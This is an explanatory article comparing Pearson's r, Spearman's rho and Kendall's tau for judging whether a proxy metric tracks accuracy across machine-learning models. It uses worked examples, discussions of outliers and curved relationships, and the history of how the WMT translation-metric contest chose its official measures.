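# Pearson, Spearman or Kendall: checking whether a proxy metric tracks accuracy across models

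## What is being checked, and how the three coefficients are computed

Researchers usually compare machine-learning models by accuracy, the share of test questions a model answers correctly. Accuracy can be expensive to measure because some tests need expert graders or a system that runs code, and others have thousands of questions. Early in training, a model may also get too few hard questions right for its accuracy to be informative. In these cases, researchers use a proxy metric, a substitute for accuracy that is cheaper, faster or available earlier.

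To check whether a proxy metric tracks accuracy, researchers take several models with known values for both and compute a correlation coefficient, a number between -1 and 1 that summarises how the two move together. The three common coefficients are Pearson's r, Spearman's rho and Kendall's tau. Papers often report two of them, and their values rarely match.

The check uses a table with one row per model, and each row holds that model's proxy score and accuracy. Each model is therefore one point on a scatter plot, however many test questions it answers. For example, eighteen models that each answer a thousand questions give eighteen points.

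Loss is probably the most familiar proxy. A language model predicts text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and its cross-entropy loss is the average negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual next token. Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*, measured the loss of 18 reasoning models on 10 million tokens of web text and compared it with their accuracy on six hard benchmarks (standard test sets) in mathematics, science, programming and professional knowledge. Spearman's rho between the two averaged only 0.36. They then built 80 other proxies from how each model predicts the tokens of a solution written by a stronger model. A learned combination of the 80 reached 0.81 on benchmarks left out of the fitting, although the test included the models used to fit it.

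Another proxy is an image classifier's confidence, which is the highest probability it gives any label for each image, averaged over a test set. Computing it needs no answer key. *Confidence and Dispersity as Signals* (Deng, Tu and colleagues, 2025) compared this average with accuracy across 180 classifiers from a public collection and 90 vision-language models. Rho averaged 0.81 on variants of ImageNet, a large photo-labelling test, but was only 0.19 across 45 models that look for tumours in tissue slides.

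A small benchmark can also serve as a proxy for a large one. *Efficient Benchmarking Is Just Feature Selection and Multiple Regression* (Bowyer, Locatelli and Cao, 2026) selects as little as 5% of a benchmark's questions and predicts a model's full score from its answers to them. It evaluates the predictions by their error and by Spearman's rho and Kendall's tau between predicted and true scores.

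### The three coefficients on five models

Pearson's coefficient dates from 1896 and Spearman's from 1904, according to de Winter, Gosling and Potter (2016), in *Comparing the Pearson and Spearman Correlation Coefficients Across Distributions and Sample Sizes*. Maurice Kendall proposed his in 1938. All three are easy to work out by hand for a handful of models. Here are five invented ones, with ranks counted from the lowest score up:

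| Model | Proxy score | Accuracy (%) | Proxy rank | Accuracy rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 52 | 1 | 2 |
| B | 20 | 50 | 2 | 1 |
| C | 30 | 61 | 3 | 4 |
| D | 40 | 58 | 4 | 3 |
| E | 50 | 70 | 5 | 5 |

Pearson's r measures how closely the points lie on a straight line, and it works from the values themselves. Write x for a model's proxy score, y for its accuracy, and x̄ and ȳ for the two averages. Then

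r = Σ(x − x̄)(y − ȳ) / √( Σ(x − x̄)² × Σ(y − ȳ)² )

where Σ means "add up over all models". The average proxy score is 30 and the average accuracy is 58.2, which gives these deviations:

| Model | x − 30 | y − 58.2 | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | −20 | −6.2 | 124 |
| B | −10 | −8.2 | 82 |
| C | 0 | 2.8 | 0 |
| D | 10 | −0.2 | −2 |
| E | 20 | 11.8 | 236 |

A product is positive when a model is above average on both measures or below average on both. The products add up to 440. The squared deviations add up to 1,000 for the proxy and 252.8 for accuracy, so the denominator is √(1,000 × 252.8), about 502.8, and r = 440 / 502.8 = 0.88. The division removes the units, so r is the same whether accuracy is written as 0.52 or 52%. The coefficient reaches 1 only if every point lies exactly on one rising line.

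Spearman's rho is Pearson's r computed on the ranks. Both columns of ranks average 3. The deviations are −2, −1, 0, 1, 2 for the proxy and −1, −2, 1, 0, 2 for accuracy, and their products add up to 2 + 2 + 0 + 0 + 4 = 8. The squared deviations add up to 10 in each column, so rho = 8 / √(10 × 10) = 0.80. When no two models share a score, a shortcut gives the same answer. With d for the difference between a model's two ranks and n for the number of models,

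rho = 1 − 6Σd² / ( n(n² − 1) )

In the example, d is −1, 1, −1, 1 and 0. The squares add up to 4, so rho = 1 − (6 × 4) / (5 × 24) = 1 − 24/120 = 0.80. The shortcut fails when models tie, but Pearson's formula on the ranks still works if tied models each get the average of the ranks they occupy.

Kendall's tau compares models two at a time, using only which of the two ranks higher. A pair is concordant if the proxy and accuracy put its two models in the same order, and discordant if they put them in opposite orders. Tau is the number of concordant pairs minus the number of discordant pairs, divided by the total number of pairs, n(n − 1)/2. Ties are neither concordant nor discordant, and versions of tau differ in how they count them. Five models make ten pairs. Two of these are discordant, because the proxy puts B above A and D above C, while A is more accurate than B (52 to 50) and C is more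 accurate than D (61 to 58). The other eight pairs are concordant, so tau = (8 − 2) / 10 = 0.60.

The abstract of Kendall (1938), in *A new measure of rank correlation*, promises a coefficient that "is easy to calculate and has a natural interpretation". For someone testing a proxy, the useful interpretation is the share of pairs it gets right. Call the number of concordant pairs C and the number of all pairs P. Without ties, every pair that is not concordant is discordant, so

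tau = ( C − (P − C) ) / P = 2C/P − 1

and therefore C/P = (1 + tau)/2. A tau of 0.60 means that the proxy puts 80% of pairs in the right order, here 8 out of 10. A tau of 0 means half of them, which is what coin flips would achieve on average. Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Kendall coefficient of rank correlation* builds the definition on the same count: its S is twice the number of correctly ordered pairs minus the number of all pairs (16 − 10 = 6 in the example), and tau is 2S / ( n(n − 1) ), or 12/20.

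The share of correctly ordered pairs is called pairwise accuracy or decision accuracy. Patel and colleagues, who compare sets of training text rather than models, use "decision accuracy" to mean the fraction of pairs of these sets that a proxy ranks correctly.

### Why the three numbers differ

In the example, rho and the share of correct pairs are both 0.80. That is a coincidence, and it disappears when the accuracies change a little. The proxy scores stay at 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50 in each row below:

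| Accuracies of A, B, C, D, E | r | rho | tau | Pairs in the right order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 52, 50, 61, 58, 70 | 0.88 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 8 of 10 |
| 52, 50, 61, 58, 62 | 0.82 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 8 of 10 |
| 52, 58, 50, 61, 70 | 0.78 | 0.70 | 0.60 | 8 of 10 |

In the middle row, model E is still the best, but by one point instead of nine. The order of the models is the same, so rho and tau stay the same, but r can change because it depends on the size of the gaps.

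The bottom row reassigns the original five accuracies among the models. C now comes last, behind A and B, which makes A-C and B-C the two discordant pairs. Tau is unchanged because the number of discordant pairs is still two. Rho also depends on how far each model has moved. C is two ranks out of place and contributes 4 to the sum of squared differences, while A and B contribute 1 each. The sum rises from 4 to 6, so rho falls.

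So r looks at distances, rho at displacements in the ranking and tau at pairs. They also run on different scales, and more data does not bring them together. De Winter and colleagues give the relationship for two measurements that jointly follow a normal distribution (the bell curve) and an unlimited sample:

rho = (6/π) × arcsin(r/2)  and  tau = (2/π) × arcsin(r)

Putting in three values of r gives the following.

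| r | rho | tau | Share of pairs in the right order |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.33 | 67% |
| 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.59 | 80% |
| 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.71 | 86% |

Each row gives three coefficients for the same relationship, so an r of 0.80 for one proxy and a tau of 0.59 for another give no reason to prefer the first. Under these ideal conditions, r and rho never differ by more than about 0.018. They differ more when there are few models. De Winter and colleagues calculate that for a true r of 0.80, samples of five give an average r of 0.75 and an average rho of 0.69. Any single sample of five can give coefficients far from these averages, and chance alone can produce coefficients as high as those in the worked example.

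*CoEval* (2026) describes a way to rank language models without an answer key, using verdicts from a panel of judges. For thirteen models whose accuracy was known, the ranking from a plain average of the verdicts agreed with the accuracy ranking at a rho of 0.88 and a tau of 0.76. Giving more weight to informative questions and reliable judges raised these to 0.95 and 0.87. The same improvement in the ranking therefore added 0.07 to rho and 0.11 to tau. If no models tied, the taus mean that about 88% of pairs were in the same order as accuracy before the change and a little over 93% after it.

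Rho can also be clearly lower than r, or about the same. *On Predicting the Post-training Potential of Pre-trained LLMs* (2026) tests a score meant to predict how well a model will perform after post-training, the later training that turns a raw text predictor into an assistant. On the benchmark AdvancedIF, r is 0.91 and rho is 0.84, while on WritingBench they are 0.62 and 0.63. A gap like the one on AdvancedIF suggests that r reflects something in the spacing of the scores that their order doesn't capture, and a scatter plot is the quickest way to see what it is.

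### When a lower proxy score is better

Loss falls as models improve, so a good loss-based proxy gives a negative coefficient. Suppose the five models had losses of 3.0, 2.8, 2.6, 2.4 and 2.2 in place of their proxy scores. The coefficients would be r = −0.88, rho = −0.80 and tau = −0.60. The proxy is as good as before, but the formula for the share of correct pairs gives (1 − 0.60)/2 = 20%, because it counts a pair as correct when the model with the higher score is the better one.

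The simplest remedy is to multiply the proxy by −1 first, which reverses the sign of all three coefficients without changing their size. Patel and colleagues include this step in the definition of their proxies, so that higher always means better. Deng and colleagues get the same result by reporting −rho for the two of their metrics that fall as accuracy rises. Taking the reciprocal (1 divided by the loss) also reverses the order, but it changes the spacing between values, so r moves to 0.89, while rho and tau are 0.80 and 0.60.

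Reporting the absolute value, as Patel and colleagues do for individual benchmarks, is riskier because it can hide that a proxy ranks models backwards on one of them. Deciding the expected direction in advance and keeping the sign is safer.

### Across models or across questions

"Confidence correlates with accuracy" can mean two things. Across models, it means that models with higher average confidence tend to be more accurate, and each data point is a model. Within one model, it means that the model tends to be more confident on the test questions it gets right, and each data point is a question. From here on, correlation means correlation across models unless the text says otherwise.

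The two can point in opposite directions. Take three models that answer ten questions each:

| Model | Right answers | Confidence when right | Confidence when wrong | Average confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 4 | 50 | 55 | 53 |
| Q | 6 | 65 | 70 | 67 |
| R | 8 | 80 | 85 | 81 |

Average confidence rises by 14 points for every 20 points of accuracy, so r is exactly 1 across the three models. Within each model, confidence is always higher on the wrong answers, and r between confidence and correctness is exactly −1. Average confidence would therefore identify the most accurate of these models, but using confidence to decide which of their answers to trust would favor the wrong ones.

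Real models can behave a little like this. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026), a case study of six language models, correlates stated confidence with correctness within each model. The correlation was negative for Gemini 3.1 Pro, Grok 4.5 and GPT-4o, and indistinguishable from zero for GPT-5.6 Sol and DeepSeek V4. DeepSeek's confidence hardly varied between questions, which left little variation to correlate with correctness. Average confidence did vary between models, from 62.4 to 88.3. These results don't show whether average confidence tracks accuracy across models, which needs a separate check with one point per model.

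Machine translation researchers found the same difference years ago with BLEU, which scores a translation by its overlap with a human one. *On conducting better validation studies of automatic metrics in natural language generation* (2019) cites correlations with human judgement above 0.9 when each point is a translation system and below 0.5 when each point is a sentence. One explanation it offers is that a metric may identify bad output but not distinguish average output from good.

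The order of averaging and correlating also matters. *Evaluating Whether LLMs Can Reliably Connect the DOTs?* (2026) compares automatic scores with human ratings. Its "system-level" correlation, which is the across-model calculation, averages each model's scores over all test items and then correlates the averages. Its "sample-level" correlation computes a coefficient across the models for each item and then averages the coefficients. Both treat each model as a data point, but they can give different results because averaging scores over many items reduces the noise present in single-item scores.

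Each point in the correlation can also be a test set instead of a model. Deng and colleagues distinguish ranking many models on one test set from tracking one model across many test sets. Average confidence worked well for tracking one model on CIFAR-10, a small-image test. A linear fit from average confidence to accuracy explained 89% of the variation in accuracy across versions of the test, averaged over three classifiers. But when Deng and colleagues used average confidence to rank 65 classifiers on one noise-corrupted version, rho was 0.05.

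## Choosing a coefficient by the question asked

Which coefficient to compute depends on what the proxy is for. Suppose a company is considering a newer model that scores higher on the proxy but costs more to run. It needs to know roughly how much more accurate the newer model will be. A researcher choosing between two versions of a model they trained only needs to know whether the version with the higher proxy score is more accurate.

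Pearson's r suits the company because, when r is close to 1, equal steps in the proxy go with equal steps in accuracy. The company can then read the expected gain off a straight line, though it has to estimate the line's slope separately because r does not give it. Kendall's tau suits the researcher because it converts directly into the share of pairs that the proxy puts in the right order. Spearman's rho suits someone drawing up a shortlist, who can tolerate neighbours trading places but not the best model ranked near the bottom, because rho falls most when a model lands far from its proper place in the ranking.

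### A perfect order on a curve

Six invented models have these scores:

| Proxy score | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy (%) | 20 | 60 | 80 | 88 | 91 | 92 |

The proxy orders every pair of models correctly, so rho and tau are both 1. Pearson's r is only 0.88 because accuracy levels off as the proxy rises. The first step up in the proxy adds 40 points of accuracy, and the next four add 20, 8, 3 and 1.

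With this proxy, the researcher choosing between two versions would always pick the more accurate one. The company would make large errors if it used a straight line to predict accuracy from the proxy. The best-fitting line rises by 13.2 points of accuracy per point of proxy. It predicts 39% for the weakest model, which actually scores 20%, and 105% for the strongest. When the proxy score rises from 4 to 6, the line predicts a gain of 26 points, but the real gain is 4.

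When rho and tau are near 1 and r is clearly lower, the relationship between the proxy and accuracy is usually curved. The proxy is still good for ranking models, but the change in accuracy that goes with a one-point gain in the proxy depends on where a model sits on the curve.

### A straight line with close pairs swapped

The opposite disagreement looks like this:

| Proxy score | 10 | 11 | 30 | 31 | 50 | 51 |
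|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy (%) | 41 | 40 | 61 | 60 | 81 | 80 |

Here r is 0.998, rho is 0.83 and tau is 0.60. A straight line predicts each model's accuracy to within one point, which is about as precise as the company could need. But the proxy ranks the less accurate model higher in each of the three close pairs, which are the only difficult ones. It orders the other 12 pairs correctly, or 80% of the 15 possible pairs.

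A formula that Xu, Hou and colleagues (2010), in *Comparison of Spearman's rho and Kendall's tau*, use to unify the three coefficients makes it clear why they disagree so much. Take every pair of models i and j, and write a for the difference between the two on the proxy and b for their difference in accuracy. Then

coefficient = Σab / √( Σa² × Σb² )

where the sums run over all pairs. If a and b are differences in value, the result is r. If they are differences in rank, it is rho. If they are only signs (+1 or −1 for which model is higher), it is tau. For the swapped set the sums come out as follows.

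| What a and b are | Sum from the 12 correct pairs | Sum from the 3 swapped pairs | Denominator | Coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Differences in value | 9,594 | −3 | 9,609 | r = 0.998 |
| Differences in rank | 90 | −3 | 105 | rho = 0.83 |
| Signs | 12 | −3 | 15 | tau = 0.60 |

The swapped pairs subtract 3 in every row. This has little effect in the first row, where a pair of distant models, such as the first and the last, contributes 41 × 39 = 1,599 on its own. In the last row every pair has the same weight, so three swapped pairs out of fifteen have a large effect.

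A high r with a lower rho and tau therefore often means that the proxy separates the weak models from the strong ones but fails among models of similar quality. (One model far from the rest can produce the same pattern, which a later section takes up.)

If the three discordant pairs instead came from a single model being three ranks out of place, tau would still be 0.60, but rho would fall from 0.83 to 0.66.

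Deutsch, Foster and Freitag (2023), in *Ties Matter*, draw the same contrast for translation metrics. They compare a noisy metric that follows a straight line overall with a perfectly ordered one that follows a curve. Pearson's r is much higher for the first and Kendall's tau for the second. Spearman's rho is a compromise, closer to Pearson's r on the noisy metric and to Kendall's tau on the curved one. They advise measuring both Pearson and Kendall when a linear relationship and the correct ranking both matter.

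### When a transformation straightens the curve

When r is low because the relationship is curved, changing the scale of the proxy or of accuracy can sometimes make the relationship linear. Two transformations are common.

The first is the logarithm of the loss. (This is different from "log loss", another name for cross-entropy loss itself.) It works when each halving of the loss raises accuracy by the same amount. If five models have losses of 3.2, 1.6, 0.8, 0.4 and 0.2 and accuracies of 50, 60, 70, 80 and 90%, r is −0.93 between accuracy and the loss, and exactly −1 between accuracy and the logarithm of the loss.

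The second is the logit of accuracy. For an accuracy p written as a fraction,

logit(p) = ln( p / (1 − p) )

which is the logarithm of the ratio of right answers to wrong ones. The logit stretches the scale near 0% and 100%. Going from 98% to 99% halves the number of errors, and on the logit scale it counts for as much as going from 50% to 67%. The transformation works when accuracy follows an S-shaped logistic curve that levels off at 0% and 100%. Models with proxy scores from 1 to 6 and accuracies of 50, 73, 88, 95, 98 and 99% have an r of 0.91, and the logit raises it to 0.999.

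It does less for the curve at the start of this section, where r rises only from 0.88 to 0.93. Accuracy there levels off near 92% instead of 100%, which might happen if the benchmark's answer key has some errors. Taking the logarithm of the proxy as well brings r to 0.99, but that is a weak result, because with six points and a few transformations to try, one of them will usually give a nearly straight line. A transformation is more convincing if the researcher has a reason for it beforehand, or if it already worked on other models.

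The logit is undefined for an accuracy of exactly 0% or 100%. Also, guessing on a multiple-choice test with four options gives 25% accuracy, so the curve levels off at 25% instead of 0%. Rescaling accuracy to (p − 0.25)/0.75 before taking the logit corrects for this floor for models that score above chance.

A transformation also changes what r means. If r is 1 after the logit transformation, equal steps in the proxy correspond to equal steps in the logit of accuracy, which amount to fewer percentage points as accuracy approaches 100%. The company in the example would have to convert its prediction back to percentages before deciding what to pay.

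Rho and tau don't change under any transformation that keeps the order of the scores. Xu and colleagues give this as one reason to use them, for instance when a sensor distorts its readings nonlinearly. A researcher who cares only about the order of the scores doesn't need to decide whether to transform them.

### How the machine translation contest changed its measure

The Conference on Machine Translation (WMT) has run a yearly contest for translation metrics since 2007 and has changed its official coefficient more than once. These metrics are proxies for human judgements of translation quality instead of accuracy. The contest compares them with human scores for whole translation systems and for single passages, called segments. The comparison of systems is the same calculation as a correlation across models.

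WMT began with Spearman's rho and replaced it with Pearson's r in 2014. *Tangled up in BLEU* (Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn, 2020) explains that the change was made because many systems have almost the same human score, and rho harshly penalises a metric that orders them differently. The swapped set above shows the difference, with a rho of 0.83 and an r of 0.998.

This is a good argument when the small differences are mostly noise, as small differences in accuracy can be. A model that answers 60% of 1,000 questions correctly has a standard error of about 1.5 percentage points, so a one-point lead over another model could easily disappear on a fresh set of questions. A proxy that ranks those two models in the opposite order may not be wrong.

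Mathur and colleagues have two replies. First, r is very sensitive to outliers. Second, researchers use metrics to compare two systems at a time, whether to claim a new record, choose a design or decide if a result is worth publishing, and the systems are usually similar in quality. The pairs that matter are therefore the close ones, which have almost no effect on r. A metric could have an r of 0.998 and still rank the two systems in the wrong order every time a researcher used it to check a small improvement.

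The contest later switched to pairwise accuracy, which *Mind Which Bird You Favour* (2026) says was introduced in 2021. According to *Feeding Two Birds or Favoring One?* (2025), pairwise accuracy and its successor became more widely used because they directly test whether a metric agrees with human preferences between two translations or systems. The switch was in effect a move to Kendall, since pairwise accuracy can be calculated directly from Kendall's tau when there are no ties.

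Pairwise accuracy also brought back the complaint of 2014, since it penalizes swapping two near-equal systems as much as swapping the best and the worst. Its successor, soft pairwise accuracy, addresses this with p-values. For each pair of systems, a statistical test on the human scores gives a p-value for the claim that the first is better, and the same test on the metric's scores gives another. Each pair earns a credit of 1 minus the difference between the two p-values, and the final score is the average credit.

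Suppose the human scores barely separate two systems, with a p-value of 0.4, and the metric slightly favors the opposite order, with a p-value of 0.6. Ordinary pairwise accuracy gives this pair no credit, while the soft version gives it 0.8. If the human p-value is 0.01 and the metric's is 0.99, both clearly separate the systems but in opposite orders, so the soft credit is only 0.02. If the three swapped pairs above all had p-values of 0.4 and 0.6 and the other twelve earned full credit, the soft score would be (12 + 3 × 0.8)/15 = 0.96, compared with an ordinary pairwise accuracy of 0.80.

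In 2024 the WMT organisers removed Pearson's r and made soft pairwise accuracy the official measure at the system level. *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems* (Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues, 2025) kept soft pairwise accuracy for systems and evaluated metrics on 16 language pairs, with around 20 translation systems each. For segments, it used a pairwise accuracy that also gives credit for correctly predicted ties.

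For the 2026 edition, WMT (2026) announced a ranking by correlation with human scores at both the segment and system levels, and left the details for later. *Hy-MT3* (Tencent Hunyuan Team, 2026) describes the official measures while testing a metric of the team's own. The system-level measure is again soft pairwise accuracy, the segment-level measure is a new one called Pairwise Difference Pearson, and the overall score is the average of the two. *Don't Sweat the Small Stuff* (2025) had argued for correlating pairwise differences in this way. For each pair of translations of the same text, the method takes the difference between their metric scores and the difference between their human scores, then computes Pearson's r between these differences over many pairs. Large differences dominate the result, as they do in the first row of the table of sums above.

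So half of the 2026 score is again a Pearson coefficient. By contrast, the *Speech Translation Metrics track* at IWSLT, a conference on spoken-language translation, uses soft pairwise accuracy for systems and a version of Kendall's tau for segments.

The reasoning behind soft pairwise accuracy is also useful for checking a proxy against accuracy. Whether a swap of two close models should count depends on whether their accuracies really differ, which you can check using the test questions. Neither r nor tau accounts for this. Pearson's r gives little weight to any small gap, even a real one, while Kendall's tau counts every gap in full, even if it is noise.

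### How much each coefficient varies by chance

The choice of coefficient also affects precision. Two researchers who test the same proxy on different models will get different values, and these values vary more for some coefficients than for others.

De Winter and colleagues compared r and rho by simulation. For each of 25 sample sizes between 5 and 1,000, they drew 100,000 samples and measured the standard deviation of each coefficient. They did this with normally distributed data and with heavy-tailed data, in which most values lie close together and a few are very far away.

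| Population r | Normal data: extra variation in rho | Heavy tails, samples of 18: extra variation in r | Heavy tails, samples of 1,000: extra variation in r |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.7% | 8.0% | 15.5% |
| 0.4 | 3 to 4% | 13.5% | 27.3% |
| 0.8 | up to 18% | 13.5% | 38.9% |

With normal data and a population correlation of 0.8, about what one hopes for from a proxy, Spearman's rho varies up to 18% more than Pearson's r. With heavy-tailed data, r varies more than rho.

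De Winter and colleagues found the same pattern in real data when they drew samples of 200 people from large psychological datasets. On a battery of ability tests with light tails, r varied about 6% less than rho. On a questionnaire about driving errors, where most people answered "never" to most questions, r varied more than rho, by 18% for single questions and 24% for groups of questions. For single questions, rho was even closer than r to the population value of r, with an average error of 0.061 against 0.070.

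An 18% larger standard deviation matters when models are scarce. The standard deviation is roughly inversely proportional to the square root of the number of models, so making up for the difference takes about 39% more of them, or 14 models instead of 10. But a smaller standard deviation is a reason to prefer one coefficient only when both measure what the reader needs to know. However stable r is, it does not measure how often the proxy picks the better of two models.

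De Winter and colleagues did not simulate tau. Xu and colleagues compared tau with rho, using normal data without ties. To put both coefficients on one scale, they first converted each into an estimate of the underlying r by inverting the formulas from the previous section.

In large samples, tau is at least as precise as rho at every strength of correlation. Both have an efficiency of 0.91 relative to r when the true correlation is zero. As the true correlation approaches 1, the efficiency falls to 0.83 for tau and 0.69 for rho, so matching the precision of r on 100 models would take about 121 models with tau and about 144 with rho.

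The advantage mostly disappears with ten models. In the simulations by Xu and colleagues, the variance of the estimate at a true correlation of zero was 0.119 for rho and 0.133 for tau, so rho was slightly better. At 0.8 it was 0.030 and 0.031. Rho did have the larger bias, meaning that its estimates were further off on average. At a true correlation of 0.8, their formulas put the average estimate too low by about 0.05 for rho, 0.03 for tau and 0.01 for r. Adding the squared bias to the variance gives almost the same total error for rho and tau, about 0.03 each. Precision therefore gives little reason to choose between these two on a typical set of models, and the question asked can decide. (Tau is somewhat more robust to a few wild points, which move it about two-thirds as much as they move rho.)

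### Choosing before seeing the results

| Question | Coefficient |
|---|---|
| Do equal gains on the proxy bring equal gains in accuracy? | Pearson's r, with a scatter plot |
| The same, when there is a known curve between them | Pearson's r after a transformation chosen in advance |
| Which of two models is more accurate? | Kendall's tau, or the share of pairs in the right order |
| Is the ranking roughly right, with no model badly misplaced? | Spearman's rho |
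| Do both the size of the gains and the order matter? | Pearson's r and Kendall's tau, both reported |
| Which of two models is better, if some gaps may be noise? | Soft pairwise accuracy |
| Only rankings are available, not scores | Spearman's rho or Kendall's tau |

Researchers should choose a coefficient before seeing the results because different coefficients can favor different proxies. Suppose the two sets of six models above came from tests of two competing proxies. The proxy with the swapped pairs has the higher r (0.998 to 0.88), but the proxy on the curve has the higher tau (1 to 0.60). A researcher who computed all the coefficients and then reported only one could make either proxy look better.

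Real comparisons change in the same way. *Analyzing and Evaluating Correlation Measures in NLG Meta-Evaluation* (Gao, Hu and colleagues, 2024) scored 32 automatic metrics for generated text with 12 correlation measures, which combine r, rho and tau with four ways of grouping the scores. On a dataset of summaries, no two measures ranked the metrics identically, and other datasets gave similar results. In *Hy-MT3*'s figures for the 2026 translation contest, the metric COMET-22 is slightly ahead of the simpler chrF on segments (0.610 to 0.601) but behind it on whole systems (0.862 to 0.890).

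Gao and colleagues also found that r distinguished between metrics most reliably, followed by rho and then tau. They measured this with significance tests on pairs of metrics, and by checking whether the metrics ranked similarly on two random halves of the data. But a coefficient can be consistent and still not fit the researcher's question. For example, r would always be higher for the proxy with the swapped pairs, even if the researcher wanted to choose within those pairs.

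Before the analysis, the researcher can write a short note recording the coefficient, the expected sign, any transformation and the list of models, since all of these leave room for choice. They can still report the other coefficients, which help a reader spot a curved relationship or a cluster of models that swap ranks. If they switch to a different coefficient after seeing the results, the write-up should give both values and explain the switch.

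## When one model is far from the rest

A set of models often includes one that is much weaker than the others, such as an old baseline, a very small model or a failed training run. One such outlier model can produce a high Pearson's r on its own. Take seven invented models for which the proxy is useless:

| Model | A | B | C | D | E | F | G |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proxy score | 60 | 61 | 62 | 63 | 64 | 65 | 66 |
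| Accuracy (%) | 74 | 72 | 70 | 76 | 73 | 75 | 71 |

Pearson's r and Spearman's rho are both exactly 0, and Kendall's tau is −0.05 because 10 of the 21 pairs are concordant and 11 are discordant. Adding model H, with a proxy score of 40 and an accuracy of 45%, raises r to 0.95, rho to 0.33 and tau to 0.21.

The proxy still can't distinguish between the first seven models. The increase comes entirely from the pairs that include H, as the pair formula from the previous section makes clear. Eight models make 28 pairs, of which seven include H:

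| What a and b are | Sum from the 21 pairs without H | Sum from the 7 pairs with H | Denominator | Coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Differences in value | 0 | 4,508 | 4,736 | r = 0.95 |
| Differences in rank | 0 | 112 | 336 | rho = 0.33 |
| Signs | −1 | 7 | 28 | tau = 0.21 |

H is 20 to 26 proxy points and 25 to 31 accuracy points below the others, while no two of the others differ by more than 6 points on either measure. Multiplying each pair's two differences gives the pairs with H far more weight than the rest. In the last row, a pair with H counts no more than any other pair.

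The best-fitting line through all eight models rises by 1.15 points of accuracy per point of proxy. It predicts that G is about 7 points more accurate than A, but G is 3 points less accurate. r is high only because H is worse than the rest on both measures.

### How far one model can move each coefficient

Saccenti (2023), in *What can go wrong when observations are not independently and identically distributed*, explains the effect by treating an outlier as a second dataset that contains a single observation. This approach leads to a formula for the new r. Let n be the number of models including the outlier, and r₀ the coefficient among the others. Let u and v be the outlier's distances from the others' average on the proxy and on accuracy, measured in standard deviations of the others (with n − 1, the number of other models, as the divisor). Then

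r = (r₀ + uv/n) / √( (1 + u²/n)(1 + v²/n) )

In the example, the first seven models have a standard deviation of 2 on both measures, so H is 11.5 standard deviations below their average on the proxy and 14 below on accuracy. Then uv/n = 11.5 × 14 / 8 = 20.1, and r = 20.1/21.1 = 0.95. The farther away H is, the closer r gets to 1. If H scored 0 on both measures, r would be 0.99.

Ranks put a limit on this, because H can't rank lower than last. Its rank is 1 on both measures, and the others have ranks 2 to n, which average (n + 2)/2. H is therefore n/2 ranks below their average. Adding one point at distance d from the average of n − 1 others, on both measures, adds d² × (n − 1)/n to the numerator of Pearson's formula. If the others are unrelated, they add nothing, and the numerator is

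(n/2)² × (n − 1)/n = n(n − 1)/4

For ranks without ties, the denominator is n(n² − 1)/12, and dividing by it gives rho = 3/(n + 1). For tau, H is in n − 1 of the n(n − 1)/2 pairs, all of them concordant. If the other pairs are evenly split between concordant and discordant, tau = 2/n.

| Models, including the outlier | rho | tau | Pairs in the right order |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 70% |
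| 8 | 0.33 | 0.25 | 63% |
| 10 | 0.27 | 0.20 | 60% |
| 20 | 0.14 | 0.10 | 55% |
| 50 | 0.06 | 0.04 | 52% |

(In the example, tau is 0.21 instead of 0.25 because the first seven models start slightly below 0.)

If the others do have some relationship, with coefficients rho₀ and tau₀, the same reasoning gives

rho = ( (n − 2) rho₀ + 3 ) / (n + 1)  and  tau = ( (n − 2) tau₀ + 2 ) / n

An outlier can also push the coefficients down. If the proxy ranks the least accurate model first, the 3 and the 2 become −3 and −2. If H's proxy score were 86 instead of 40, r would be −0.95 and rho −0.33.

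These formulas explain why Spearman's rho resists outliers less well than its reputation suggests when there are few models. De Winter and colleagues took 200 observations and added one more, trying every position up to 5 standard deviations from the average. Pearson's r started at 0.231 and ended up between 0.100 and 0.312, depending on the position. Rho started at 0.222 and stayed between 0.204 and 0.233, exactly the range that the formula gives for n = 201. For seven models with the same starting values, an eighth could move rho to anywhere between −0.19 and 0.48, and r to anywhere between −0.70 and 0.81.

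One argument for Pearson also depends on the number of data points. *Don't Sweat the Small Stuff* simulated damaged data for single translated passages and found that Pearson-type measures resisted random noise best but were less robust to one extreme outlier. It treats noise as the bigger concern, which is reasonable for passages, where each score is one of a great many, but much less so for eight models.

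### Outliers in the 2019 translation contest

Mathur and colleagues found the problem in the 2019 data from WMT, the machine translation contest, which still used Pearson's r at the time. They removed outlier systems and recomputed the correlations between metric scores and annotators' ratings of each system's translations, which ranged from 0 to 100. The table shows their results for BLEU and for YiSi-2, a metric that compares a translation directly with the source text, without needing a human translation.

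| Language pair | Systems (outliers removed) | BLEU, all systems | BLEU, without outliers | YiSi-2, all systems | YiSi-2, without outliers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English–German | 22 (2) | 0.97 | 0.81 | 0.92 | −0.01 |
| English–Russian | 12 (1) | 0.98 | 0.95 | −0.77 | 0.13 |
| Gujarati–English | 11 (1) | 0.83 | 0.97 | −0.57 | 0.82 |
| English–Kazakh | 11 (2) | 0.85 | 0.58 | 0.34 | 0.69 |
| Lithuanian–English | 11 (1) | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.44 | 0.35 |

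YiSi-2 on English–German is a real version of the example with model H. It correctly gave the worst system a very low score, but its scores for the 20 ordinary systems were uncorrelated with the human ratings. On English–Russian, it gave a bad system a very high score, which made the overall correlation strongly negative even though scores and ratings were almost unrelated among the other systems.

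The outliers also hid differences between metrics. On English–German, r was 0.97 for BLEU and 0.99 for the newer metric YiSi-1, but without the two outliers the values were 0.81 and 0.92. Mathur and colleagues drew random samples of ten English–German systems. Whenever a sample included the most extreme outlier, every metric they plotted had an r above 0.97. A researcher with such a sample would have had almost no basis for choosing between the metrics.

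The effect was not universal. BLEU barely changed on Lithuanian–English, and on Gujarati–English it improved, because most metrics had overrated the outlier.

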